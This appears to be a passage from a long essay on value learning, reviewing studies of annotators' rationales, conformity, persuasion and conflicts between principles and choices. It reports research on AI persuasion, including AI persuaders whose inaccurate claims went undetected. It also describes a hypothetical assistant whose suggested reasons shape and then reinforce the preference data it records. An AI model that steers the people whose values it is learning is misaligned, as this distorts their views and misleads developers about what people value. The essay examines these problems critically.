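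The results of the direct comparisons are less impressive because the better versions also tended to be longer. The researchers had some lawyers judge new pairs in which the lower-quality version was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance, which would cut the 67% to roughly 56%. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the best version as much as being shorter hurts it. Longer legal work may also really be better if it covers more exceptions.

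The known answer is also less certain in this study than in the web page experiment. It is the quality the researchers asked the model for, and another language model, GPT-5.4, preferred the "excellent" version to the "good" one only 69 times out of 100. The lawyers' direct comparisons matched their colleagues' majority view 66% of the time.

These results don't contradict Quan's. His annotators scored the criteria and then formed an overall preference, which could include anything the criteria had missed. In *JudgmentBench*, the rubric score was just the sum of the lawyers' points. Quan also measured agreement between annotators, while the main results in *JudgmentBench* are about accuracy, and a shared list of criteria could easily improve agreement without improving accuracy. Neither study asked annotators to write their own reasons.

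### Time, vocabulary and order

Annotators who have to give a reason may simply read more. De Langis and colleagues found that people often skipped the later parts of answers, especially the answers they rejected. Having to write about both answers might make them read to the end, but a comprehension question about the last paragraph might do the same. Extra time probably doesn't explain the gains among experienced workers in the web page experiment, because the excerpt took them only two more seconds. Slow reading isn't a sign of a good label either. In de Langis and colleagues' study, people who disagreed with each other read slightly more slowly than people who agreed (338 versus 315 milliseconds per word), perhaps because difficult pairs take longer.

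A shared vocabulary is a bigger problem for preferences than for web pages. If annotators all have to explain their choices in terms of accuracy and completeness, they may give less weight to brevity or charm, even if they value them. A developer would see higher agreement and might conclude that the labels had become less noisy, when the instructions had suppressed a real difference between people. This is worse for a value learner than ordinary noise, because collecting more labels wouldn't reveal the missing preference.

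It also matters whether annotators write the rationale before or after the label. Writing reasons first seems to have distorted people's choices of posters in Wilson's study, and it could do the same to labels, especially when the request is for something like a poem. A rationale written afterwards can't influence the label, but annotators who expect to write one may still pick the answer that is easier to defend. They may also look for support after deciding. In de Langis and colleagues' study, people reread the answer they chose in 38% of cases and the one they rejected in 25%. The researchers suggest that people were checking their choice, but gathering reasons for it would produce much the same figures.

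### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies randomly assigned people to write a rationale before their label, after it or not at all, and then had them label the same pairs again. An experiment that did could go as follows:

1. The researchers pay annotators by the hour and assign them to groups only after they have accepted the job. They keep track of everyone who quits, and compare the groups both with and without those people's labels.
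2. One group writes a rationale before each label. A second group labels all the pairs, and only then learns that it must go back and explain each label. A third group writes no rationales. A fourth writes a short summary of both answers before each label, which takes about as long as a rationale but doesn't require any reasons.
3. Everyone labels the same 60 pairs. In 20 of them, one answer contains a clear mistake, such as a wrong date, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The other 40 pairs have no correct answer.
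4. Three weeks later, everyone labels the pairs again without writing anything. Half the pairs appear exactly as before. For the other half, the answers change places and the question becomes "Which answer would you rather not receive?"
5. After this second round of labels, the first two groups explain some of their choices again. Coders who don't know which explanations come from the same person check whether the same reasons recur.

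Each annotator should use her own words, since a menu or a list of criteria would supply a shared vocabulary. The main explanations then predict different results, compared with writing nothing:

| What writing a rationale does | Agreement between annotators | Same label three weeks later | Accuracy on pairs with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes people judge more carefully | Rises | Rises | Rises more than with summaries |
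| Only makes people read more | Rises | Rises | Rises about as much as with summaries |
| Pushes people towards a common standard | Rises | Changes little | Changes little |
| Commits people to what they wrote | Changes little | Rises | Changes little |

The outcome in the last row is a real possibility, given Strandberg and colleagues' results with planted answers. If commitment is the explanation, the second group should repeat its labels more often than the third, even though both made their first labels without writing anything. A third round some months later would help show whether the effect lasts.

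The experiment would have to be much larger than the 2026 retest. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 68% to 75% in the share of labels that annotators repeat would require about 650 repeated comparisons per group, if they were all independent. In practice, each group would need more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

The reworded pairs in step 4 test frame invariance. Suppose annotators who wrote no rationales repeat their preference on 70% of the unchanged pairs and 60% of the reworded ones, while those who wrote rationales do so on 77% and 67%, respectively. Rationales would have made labels more consistent over time, but rewording would still lower the repeat rate by ten percentage points in both groups.

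## How audiences, majorities and persuasion change stated reasons

An annotator who writes a rationale knows that somebody will read it. If she also knows what that reader thinks, she may choose reasons to suit him, and perhaps a different label. Defenders of stated reasons would hope that Nora's reasons change less under this pressure than her choice does. In front of colleagues who favor patient A, she might switch to A but still say that the children count in favor of B.

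### Answering to an audience

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. In their research review *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock found that its effects depend heavily on the audience. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, while those who don't tend to think in more complex ways and look for objections before anyone else can raise them. They are most likely to do this if they learn of the audience before forming an opinion.

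In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock asked people to write down their thoughts on controversial political issues and mark their opinions on scales. Some expected to justify themselves to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose views they didn't know, while the rest answered confidentially. Those who expected a liberal or a conservative shifted their opinions towards that person's. Those who didn't know their audience's views acknowledged more sides of an issue, and the trade-offs between them, in their written thoughts.

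Tetlock therefore collected reasons as well as verdicts, but he scored the reasons for complexity, much as Kohlberg's coders scored the form of an argument. The scores don't show whether people who expected a liberal audience cited more liberal reasons.

Two other studies come closer to the content of reasons. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. In an experiment described by Manis (1974), students who expected to give a talk about teachers' salaries heard a list of arguments for or against a raise. The expected audience did not affect how well they recalled the arguments immediately afterwards, but a week later their recall depended on whether the arguments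 suited that audience. If the same happened to Nora, she could sincerely report a different set of considerations a week after preparing to face her colleagues.

Timing also matters. In 1989, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found that people who had already committed to an opinion, and then had to account for it, wrote more defensive and one-sided thoughts. Annotators who label first and explain afterwards are in a similar position. A learner would do better to ask for Nora's thoughts before she chooses and give no hint of its own view. However, writing a brief rationale for no particular reader did little to reduce framing effects.

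In the 1970s, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues found that people's opinions shifted when they expected to discuss an issue with someone, and tended to shift back when the experimenter cancelled the discussion. They called these elastic shifts. According to Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, people may move towards the middle to look flexible and open-minded. People who are warned that a speaker will try to persuade them may also agree in advance, because giving in later would hurt their self-esteem. But they are more likely to resist if the warning mainly threatens a view they already hold.

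A learner could check for an elastic shift by asking Nora again once she no longer expects to face anyone. If she has been rehearsing arguments for A in the meantime, her choice might revert sooner than her reasons.

### A majority in favor of torture

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group at least once. Moral convictions might be harder to shift. *Opposing torture* (Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, 2012) tested this with 163 students who opposed using methods such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists.

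1. Each student sat at a computer and believed that she was meeting four other students before a face-to-face discussion.
2. The screen showed the others' opinions, which the researchers had made up. For some students all four supported the methods, and for the rest one of the four was slightly opposed.
3. The student gave her own opinion to the group, always last.
4. She then clicked a button that supposedly disconnected her from the group, and gave her opinion again in private.

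On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), the average was −2.28 before the experiment, −0.20 in front of the group and −0.23 in private. In front of the group, four in five students expressed less opposition than they had before.

Students also rated, from 1 to 5, how far their view reflected their core moral values and their beliefs about right and wrong. Each extra point of moral conviction was associated with 0.32 points less movement towards the majority, after the researchers allowed for how certain students were and how important the issue was to them. Having one ally reduced the movement by 0.86 points. Average conviction was 3.71, so by this estimate a student with the top score of 5 would still have moved about 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the average student. Skitka (2021), reviewing research on moral conviction, calls such attitudes "comparatively immune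 to authority or peer influence", but in this experiment they were only slightly more resistant to the majority.

Aramovich and colleagues take the private answers as evidence that students really changed their minds. But the students still expected a discussion and had just given the group an answer. Cialdini's participants moved back only after their discussion was cancelled, so some of the private change in Aramovich's experiment could also be temporary. That experiment also had no control group that saw no opinions, so it can't show how much answers drift without pressure, though a two-point shift is probably too large to be mostly drift.

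The students only marked a position on a scale, so we can't tell whether their reasons changed as much as their verdicts. A student who moved from −3 to 0 may still have thought that waterboarding is cruel but given more weight to preventing attacks. In that case, her reasons would have been more stable than her verdict.

A conformity experiment on moral dilemmas varied whether participants heard reasons along with an answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. One group answered on a video call after several actors had all given the same answer. On 12 of the dilemmas, this was an answer few people would normally give. A second group heard the answer from a supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. A third group heard the AI add a sentence or two of justification,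 such as an appeal to the doctrine of double effect. A fourth group answered without any influence.

The researchers report that the AI influenced people more when it gave reasons, and then nearly as much as the human majority did. The scores were 1.12 for the majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without, where a lower score is supposed to mean more conformity. The description of the measure is confusing, though, because it gives the control group's answers as the reference point, and being close to the answers of people under no influence would normally indicate independence. The researchers also interviewed 60 participants about how they explained their decisions but used the interviews only as illustrations, so we don't know whether people adopted the AI's reasons along with its verdicts.

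### Verdicts that survive the arguments

Reasons don't always have much effect on decisions. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues had people choose between two options in moral dilemmas. The participants then read and rated reasons for the option they had chosen, the other option or both, and chose again. Whichever reasons they read, they were more likely to keep their decision than to change it. People who read only opposing reasons changed slightly more often than people who read only supporting ones. The first decision predicted the final one much better than the reasons did.

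So a verdict can be steadier than the reasons people state for it. The students kept condemning Julie and Mark after dropping most of their reasons. Defenders of reasons would hope that Nora's reasons prove steadier than her verdict.

Stanley and colleagues also found that people rated the reasons for their own side more favorably, and the researchers attribute this partly to bias. If they are right, Nora's ratings will follow her choice, and a learner that collects them after she has chosen will mostly learn which patient she picked. But people may have chosen an option because they already found the reasons for it stronger. Swapping people's choices, as Johansson and Hall did, could help separate these explanations. If Nora picked B but believed she had picked A, a bias towards her own side would raise her ratings of the reasons for A.

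A verdict that resists argument can still be unstable in other ways. The people Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong studied reversed some of their judgments within a week, though nobody had argued against them. Longer exposure to arguments may have more effect than reading a page of them. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* compares students on a moral philosophy course with students on other courses, and reports that the philosophy course changed students' moral judgments.

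### Arguments written by a machine

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged versions of Switch and Push and then read a language model's arguments against their own verdict. Afterward, 32% reversed their verdict in Switch and 37% in Push. Changes seem to have been more common than in the 2018 experiments, where they were rare, but the dilemmas and arguments were different, so the comparison doesn't show that a language model argues better than a person.

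Machine-written arguments can also affect judgments about everyday life. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used questions such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People read arguments that GPT-4o had written for an answer, against it, or both, then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). For "bedroom", the argument in favor was that bedrooms are quiet and comfortable, and the one against was that many people share theirs. These arguments described circumstances that might hold, but gave no new evidence about the case.

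The table shows how the average rating differed from ratings that other people gave without any argument. The first figure in each cell is for questions about social situations and the second for questions about general knowledge.

| Argument shown | Change for the correct answer | Change for an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| In favor | −0.26 / −0.44 | +0.47 / +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 / −1.08 | −0.49 / −0.45 |
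| Both | −0.75 / −0.65 | +0.05 / −0.17 |

Oddly, an argument for the correct answer made it seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when readers see someone defend an obvious answer, they infer that it is less obvious than they thought. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two sets of raters may also have contributed. The comparison between arguments for and against avoids this problem and showed a gap of about 1.1 points for social situations and 0.8 for general knowledge.

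The last row is relevant to a learner that presents both sides in an attempt to be fair. People who saw arguments for and against a correct answer rated it about 0.7 points lower than people who saw neither, because the argument against had more effect. Asking Nora to think of reasons on both sides may reduce the influence of a heading, but giving her the reasons can shift her judgment even when the list is balanced.

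### Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour

These arguments were short and fixed, whereas *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested live conversations. People rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Compared with people who chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a random member of the public moved 4.7 points towards the persuader's position. Those who talked to elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved 8.3 points. AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

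The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This narrowed the gap, but the debaters drew level only when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, which cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted the change in attitude. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

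People changed their views here but held firm in the 2018 dilemmas. This may be partly because a scale picks up small changes that a choice between two options doesn't, but 48% of the people who began by opposing a position ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. A likelier explanation is that views on policy depend on facts that most people don't know, whereas a dilemma usually states the relevant facts. Miriam changed her mind in the same way, since she wanted the flu vaccine until she read how little it would help. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

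Most of the change wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of the participants rate the same positions again 5 to 10 months later. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that 53 people's judgments of moral scenarios had moved even further two weeks after a chatbot tried to shift them. Despite the title, the reported changes are in judgments of particular scenarios. A study with so few people and such a short follow-up is weak evidence that the effects of persuasion generally grow.

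Both studies measured people's attitudes, and one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much they gave to charity. Neither study compared people's own reasons before and after. Participants may have adopted the AI's arguments as their own and kept repeating them after their attitudes had mostly returned to where they started.

### When the learner supplies the arguments

Suppose an assistant trying to learn Nora's values lists considerations about the two patients to help her choose. She reads the list, picks B and explains her choice with an item from it. The assistant records that item as her reason. The record could be right, because a good list may remind her of something she cares about and would have overlooked. But it would look the same if she had just taken the first respectable reason on the list.

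Across many people, the error can reinforce itself. Suppose 30 people in 100 mention children unprompted. The assistant puts children at the top of its list, and 40% of the other 70 take up the suggestion, so it records children as a reason for 30 + 28 = 58 people. If it orders the next list by how often people have cited each consideration, children will stay at the top, and the data will seem to justify that ranking.

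This would look like success on the usual checks, because people would agree with each other more and would be more likely to give the same reason if they saw the same list again. Some of the recorded reasons might also rest on false claims that Nora couldn't check, such as a mistaken estimate of how long a transplant would last. A developer could run into this problem even with a small model. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that researchers can train very small models to be as persuasive as huge ones.

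Whether or not such influence is illegitimate, the assistant needs to know how large it is. It could withhold the list from a random share of people. If 58% cite children with the list and 30% without it, the list accounts for 28 percentage points. That comparison wouldn't show which people took the reason from the list. For that, the assistant would have to ask each person for her reasons before showing her anything, and record those separately from any she added after seeing the list. It should then ask again some weeks later without the list, since Nora is more likely to repeat a suggested reason unprompted if it helped her notice something she cares about.

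## When a person's principles and choices conflict, which gives way

When Nora picked B on Friday, she broke her own principle that violent offenders should always go to the back of the queue. A learner that detected the conflict could show her the principle and the choice and ask which she wants to keep. If stated reasons are more stable than preferences, we would expect people in her position to change the choice more often than the principle.

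Most of the direct tests use gambles for money, because economists have precise principles for these. They call them axioms of rational choice.

### The man who broke his own axiom

In 1952, the economist Maurice Allais presented the statistician Leonard Savage with a pair of problems at a conference in Paris. In a common version, you draw one of 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
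|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Problem 1, risky option | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Problem 2, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Problem 2, risky option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

The sure-thing principle in Savage's theory of rational choice is to ignore any event in which both options pay the same. In each problem, that means ignoring tickets 12–100. The options are then identical in the two problems, so anyone following the principle would take the safe option in both or the risky option in both. Savage, like many people, took the safe option in the first problem and the risky one in the second. On reflection he changed one of his choices and said he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original pattern was reasonable, since only the safe option in the first problem guarantees a fortune.

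Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave 29 people problems of this kind. Those who broke the principle then read an argument for following it, and those who followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Few changed their choices, and breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. But the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

The same test with 147 people and real payments gave a similar overall result, though far more people changed their minds. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's. The share who broke it stayed at about 41%, but most of them now broke it in the way Allais defended. Many people changed their choices after reading an argument, whether it was for the principle or against it.

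### Choosing a rule before breaking it

Slovic and Tversky's participants had never said they accepted the sure-thing principle, so someone who kept breaking it need not have been in conflict with herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about their principles first. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and went as follows:

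1. Participants saw six axioms as simple rules about colored circles, where each circle stood for an unknown lottery. One rule was transitivity: if you choose black over gray and gray over white, you choose black over white.
2. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. If the experimenters later drew that decision for payment, the rule really did pick the lottery.
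3. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected because people often break the axioms on them.
4. Whenever a participant had broken a rule she had picked, the screen showed the rule next to her choices and explained the conflict. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

Between 82% and 90% of participants endorsed each axiom. But people who had endorsed an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. So endorsing an axiom didn't help predict whether someone would follow it. A value learner that used Nora's principle to predict her choices could get them wrong for the same reason.

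Once participants saw the conflict, those who changed anything usually kept the rule and changed their choices. The table leaves out two of the six axioms and a few cases in which people changed both or stayed inconsistent in a new way.

| Rule | Violations | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
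| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence: a preference survives mixing both lotteries with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with better chances of every higher prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The consistency rule requires nearly the same thing as retest stability, at least within an hour. Nobody who picked the rule and then broke it dropped the rule without also changing their answers, so these people seem to have regarded a changed answer to the same question as a mistake. Nora might not see it as a mistake if her answers were four days apart.

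Dominance was the most popular axiom, yet people who broke it changed their choices least often. Like independence, it involves combining probabilities, and some participants may not have understood why their choices broke it. Dominance accounts for more than 40% of violations. Excluding those, people changed their choices in about 59% of cases and dropped the axiom in about 7%.

Participants left 37% of conflicts alone, perhaps partly because they were tired. They left 31% unresolved the first time they faced a conflict for a given axiom and 40% the last time. That difference could be chance, but in a version with more conflicts to resolve, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. Some people may also have wanted to keep the rule in general but make an exception, and Nielsen and Rehbeck let them handle each conflict separately to allow for this.

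### Whether the experimenter gives away the answer

A person who is shown how her choice conflicts with a rule may think the experimenter wants her to follow the rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that testing axioms involves some "education" or "preaching", whether the test uses arguments or a person's own endorsements.

As a check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of every axiom. The opposite of transitivity says that if you choose black over gray and gray over white, you choose white over black. Only 11% of participants picked these opposite rules, so people weren't just accepting every rule they were shown. When participants had picked an opposite rule and broken it, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. People who picked such absurd rules may have been unusual, but those who had picked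 both an axiom and its opposite still changed their choices to fit the axiom more often, in 40% of conflicts compared with 19% for the opposite.

So the content of the rule mattered, but 20% is a high rate of obedience to rules that make no sense. Some of it may be confusion or random switching, because a violation usually involves two or three choices, and changing one of them can remove the conflict. The researchers never asked people to reconsider choices that already fitted a rule, which would have shown how often they switch for no reason.

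The result was weaker online. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave 500 people a shorter version about independence alone. When people had broken independence, they changed their choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. The researchers attribute the weaker result to lower attention and understanding online, and independence is one of the harder axioms. Still, a learner that interviewed people over the internet would work under similar conditions, and could easily mistake compliance for a considered view.

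Participants also took a short test of whether they stop to check an appealing wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence principle about twice as often as they dropped the principle (36% and 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% and 30%). If careful thought led people to favor principles over choices, we would expect the high scorers to favor the principle more than the low scorers did.

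One online participant offered another explanation for siding with the rule, writing that the inconsistent choices "were the ones that troubled me most to choose". When a choice is a close call, people may let the rule override it because they never held it firmly and don't much mind which way it goes.

### Reconsidering without a rule

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 Cornell students how they would invest their retirement savings in a series of hypothetical choices. The students faced the choices under different frames, and anyone who followed certain axioms would have made the same investments under each. The economists never stated the axioms, but they showed the students where their answers differed, explained the inconsistency and let the students revise them.

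On average, the revised answers fitted almost all the axioms better. People seem willing to remove some framing effects once they can see them, which is encouraging for a learner that shows Nora both descriptions of a problem. But the students had no principle to give up, so the experiment can't show whether a principle would have lasted longer than a choice. Pointing out an inconsistency may also suggest that the experimenter wants it removed.

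### When the principle gives way

Moral principles can be less secure. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) asked people about a utilitarian principle, roughly that in matters of life and death one should do whatever saves the most lives. Most participants strongly endorsed it. The participants then read about a surgeon who could save several patients by killing a healthy person for his organs, and the overwhelming majority said the surgeon should not.

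After this one case, people believed in the principle less, and the change was still there several hours later. But a learner might use the principle for weeks or years, and this result doesn't show whether the change lasts that long. People may also have lowered their ratings because the questions made them want to look consistent.

This result is the opposite of the lottery result, probably because people felt surer about the surgeon than about the principle. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, people reversed their judgments least on the surgeon dilemma. Few people have such firm views about two unfamiliar lotteries, while a rule like transitivity looks obvious. Horne and colleagues also chose a case that counts strongly against the principle. With a milder case, people might have kept the principle and changed their verdict instead.

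Many philosophers think either one may reasonably give way. Nelson Goodman argued in 1955 that we should amend a rule of inference when it yields a conclusion we can't accept, and reject a conclusion when it breaks a rule we aren't willing to amend. John Rawls applied this idea to ethics and called the result reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and her judgments about cases fit together after she has adjusted both. In the "wide" version, she also considers rival moral theories and relevant facts.

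Nora could reach equilibrium by giving the kidney to A after all. She could also keep her choice of B and change the principle to "violent offenders go to the back of the queue unless they have young children". She would then have to test the new principle on other pairs. If following it would put a murderer with one child ahead of a law-abiding patient with none, she may have to change it again.

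A learner that always trusted the principle would overrule her about B before she could add the exception, while one that always trusted the choice would treat a click she made when tired as a counterexample. Asking how sure she is of each would help. But the order in which philosophers saw cases influenced even those who were confident in their views, and that order can also affect which principle a person endorses.

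### Agreement on reasons and agreement on policies

The political scientists Simon Niemeyer, Francesco Veri and colleagues (2024) look for a related kind of conflict in groups. In *How Deliberation Happens*, they use the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who share considerations also share preferences. Members of a citizens' forum rate a list of considerations about an issue and rank some policies. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate how closely their considerations agree and how closely their preferences agree, both as correlations. The gap for each pair is:

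gap = | agreement on considerations − agreement on preferences |

A group scores higher when pairs of members have smaller gaps between their agreement on considerations and their agreement on policies. Suppose two members, Nora and Omar, agree on most considerations about organ donation (0.8) but rank the policies in almost unrelated ways (0.1). Their gap is 0.7. If discussion brings their policy rankings closer (0.7), the gap falls to 0.1. A group can also score well without reaching a consensus. If Nora and another member, Petra, disagree equally about considerations and policies (−0.5 on each), their gap is zero.

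Across nearly twenty forums, deliberation generally raised the index. The increase was largest where organizers had worked to build the group and its norms for discussion. This suggests that people who talk an issue through end up with preferences that fit their considerations better, which would help a learner infer one from the other.

But a higher score doesn't show whether people changed their views on the considerations or their policy rankings. Nora and Omar's gap would have fallen just as much if they had kept their policy rankings and agreed less about the considerations (0.2 instead of 0.8). The index also compares people with each other, so it can give a low score to two people who are each perfectly consistent. If they agree on every consideration but weigh them differently, as Dietrich and List's model allows, they may reasonably prefer different policies.

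### Letting the written reason overrule the choice

Some developers have to decide, without asking the person, whether principles or choices give way. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, propose a method for public consultations that usually gives the written reason priority over the choice. They draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deliberating. They argue that if a value influenced a choice, we should expect to see it in the person's explanation. They say they aren't trying to model how individuals reach moral decisions, which Haidt thinks people mostly do by intuition.

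The researchers tested the method on a 2020 consultation about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving matters to the market, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices in writing. Annotators marked the values in each explanation, and the researchers used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

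The method starts from a table of which values are relevant to which policies, based on what participants in general wrote about them. A person's score for a value is the total points she gave to the policies it is relevant to. Suppose someone gives 30 points to the market policy and the rest to other policies, which produces the scores in the second column below. Her only comment on the market policy is about leadership, which has her fourth-highest score. The method therefore treats the values ranked above leadership as not being why she chose this policy, and stops counting her 30 points towards them.

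| Value | Score from choices alone | Score after her comment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Her comment changes how the method scores her choice on the market policy, but not her other choices. Nature's score stays the same because nature wasn't relevant to that policy. Leadership moves ahead of cooperation, but cost-effectiveness stays tied for first because of the points she gave other policies.

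The full version also compares a person's comments on different policies and uses comments to break ties. To evaluate it, two people who knew the consultation read participants' choices and comments and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. Where the two agreed, the full version matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as a method that used only the choices. A method that used only the comments did almost as well.

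This is weaker support for written reasons than it looks. The two evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged. They had also read the comments, so a method that used the comments was more likely to agree with them. The choices-only method was at a serious disadvantage because the starting table counted cost-effectiveness as relevant to every policy, so the method ranked cost-effectiveness first or joint first for everyone, however they divided their points. Nobody asked the participants whether the resulting rankings described them.

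Liscio and colleagues note that a mismatch can arise because a language model misread a person's comment or because her choice and stated values really conflict. They propose that an AI agent contact the people with the largest mismatches first, check that it has understood their comments, and perhaps let them revise their choices. In a simulation, starting with these people improved the estimates no faster than picking people at random. One reason may be that the procedure tended to pick people who had written so little that most of their values were tied. Large mismatches were also common throughout the data, so they were of little use in identifying who most needed to be contacted.

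The simulation took its answers from the annotators' existing labels instead of interviewing anyone, so it couldn't show what the participants would have done when they saw a mismatch. Someone who gave 30 points to the market policy but wrote only about leadership might have moved the points or added that she also wanted to keep costs down.

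## Telling noise, manipulation and legitimate revision apart

When a person changes her answer, a value learner has to decide whether to follow the change. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should then align with the earlier preference, the later one or neither. The answer depends on which of three things happened:

- **Noise** is a change in a person's answer without a change in her view.
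- **Manipulation** is a change that someone brings about by an improper kind of influence. Philosophers disagree about which kinds are improper.
- **Legitimate revision** is a change of view that the learner should follow.

Nora's switch from patient A to patient B could be noise, the result of manipulation, or a legitimate revision. Suppose the patients are real, and she says on Friday that three children depend on B.

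Nora may have found the two patients nearly tied all week and happened to read the row about children first on Friday, which would be noise. Or an acquaintance, Tom, may have sent her an article on Wednesday about what happens to children who lose a parent. Everything in it was true, but Tom didn't mention that he is a friend of B's, and he left out an equally good article about children who grow up with a violent parent. Many people would call that manipulation. Or Nora may have found both articles herself, thought about them for two days and changed her mind. In all three cases, the learner's record shows A on Monday, B on Friday and a remark about three children.

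### Answers with no view behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers who train models on human feedback rarely check whether the feedback expresses a preference at all. They sort annotators' responses into four types, each of which could describe Nora's switch:

| Type of response | How Nora's switch could be an example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
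| Non-attitude: the person has no view | She doesn't mind who gets the kidney, but the form requires an answer | Exclude the response or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference: she forms a view from whatever is salient | The heading on Friday's card makes her think of families | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task goes wrong | She misreads which column describes B | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
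| Genuine preference, which may not be firm yet | She cares about both the crimes and the children and is still making up her mind | Use the response for training |

The researchers tested the scheme on PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' answers. They found 44 cases where one annotator had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model. In one, an annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

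These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also sorted the cases by their own judgment, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of message. They treat the fact that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and thanks were labeled non-attitudes as support for the scheme, but this result mostly follows from how they did the sorting. Someone who finds stock greetings irritating on some days does have a preference, even though it is trivial.

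The paper's broader figures for PRISM are hard to interpret. It reports 136 inconsistent pairs of scores among 683 similar pairs. In 70 of the 136, the two answers were not identical, and a person can reasonably give different answers different scores. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold found 24,138 inconsistent pairs among 43,933, so the two counts must cover different kinds of pairs.

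In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

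PluriHarms attributes such gaps to the wording, but no annotator rated an identical request twice, so we don't know how much the ratings would have differed with the same wording. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators rated the two requests more than 30 points apart, yet the average ratings were 48 and 49. If the wording had an effect there, it didn't push people in one direction. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, which looks more like a framing effect, unless annotators thought one request really was worse.

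### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

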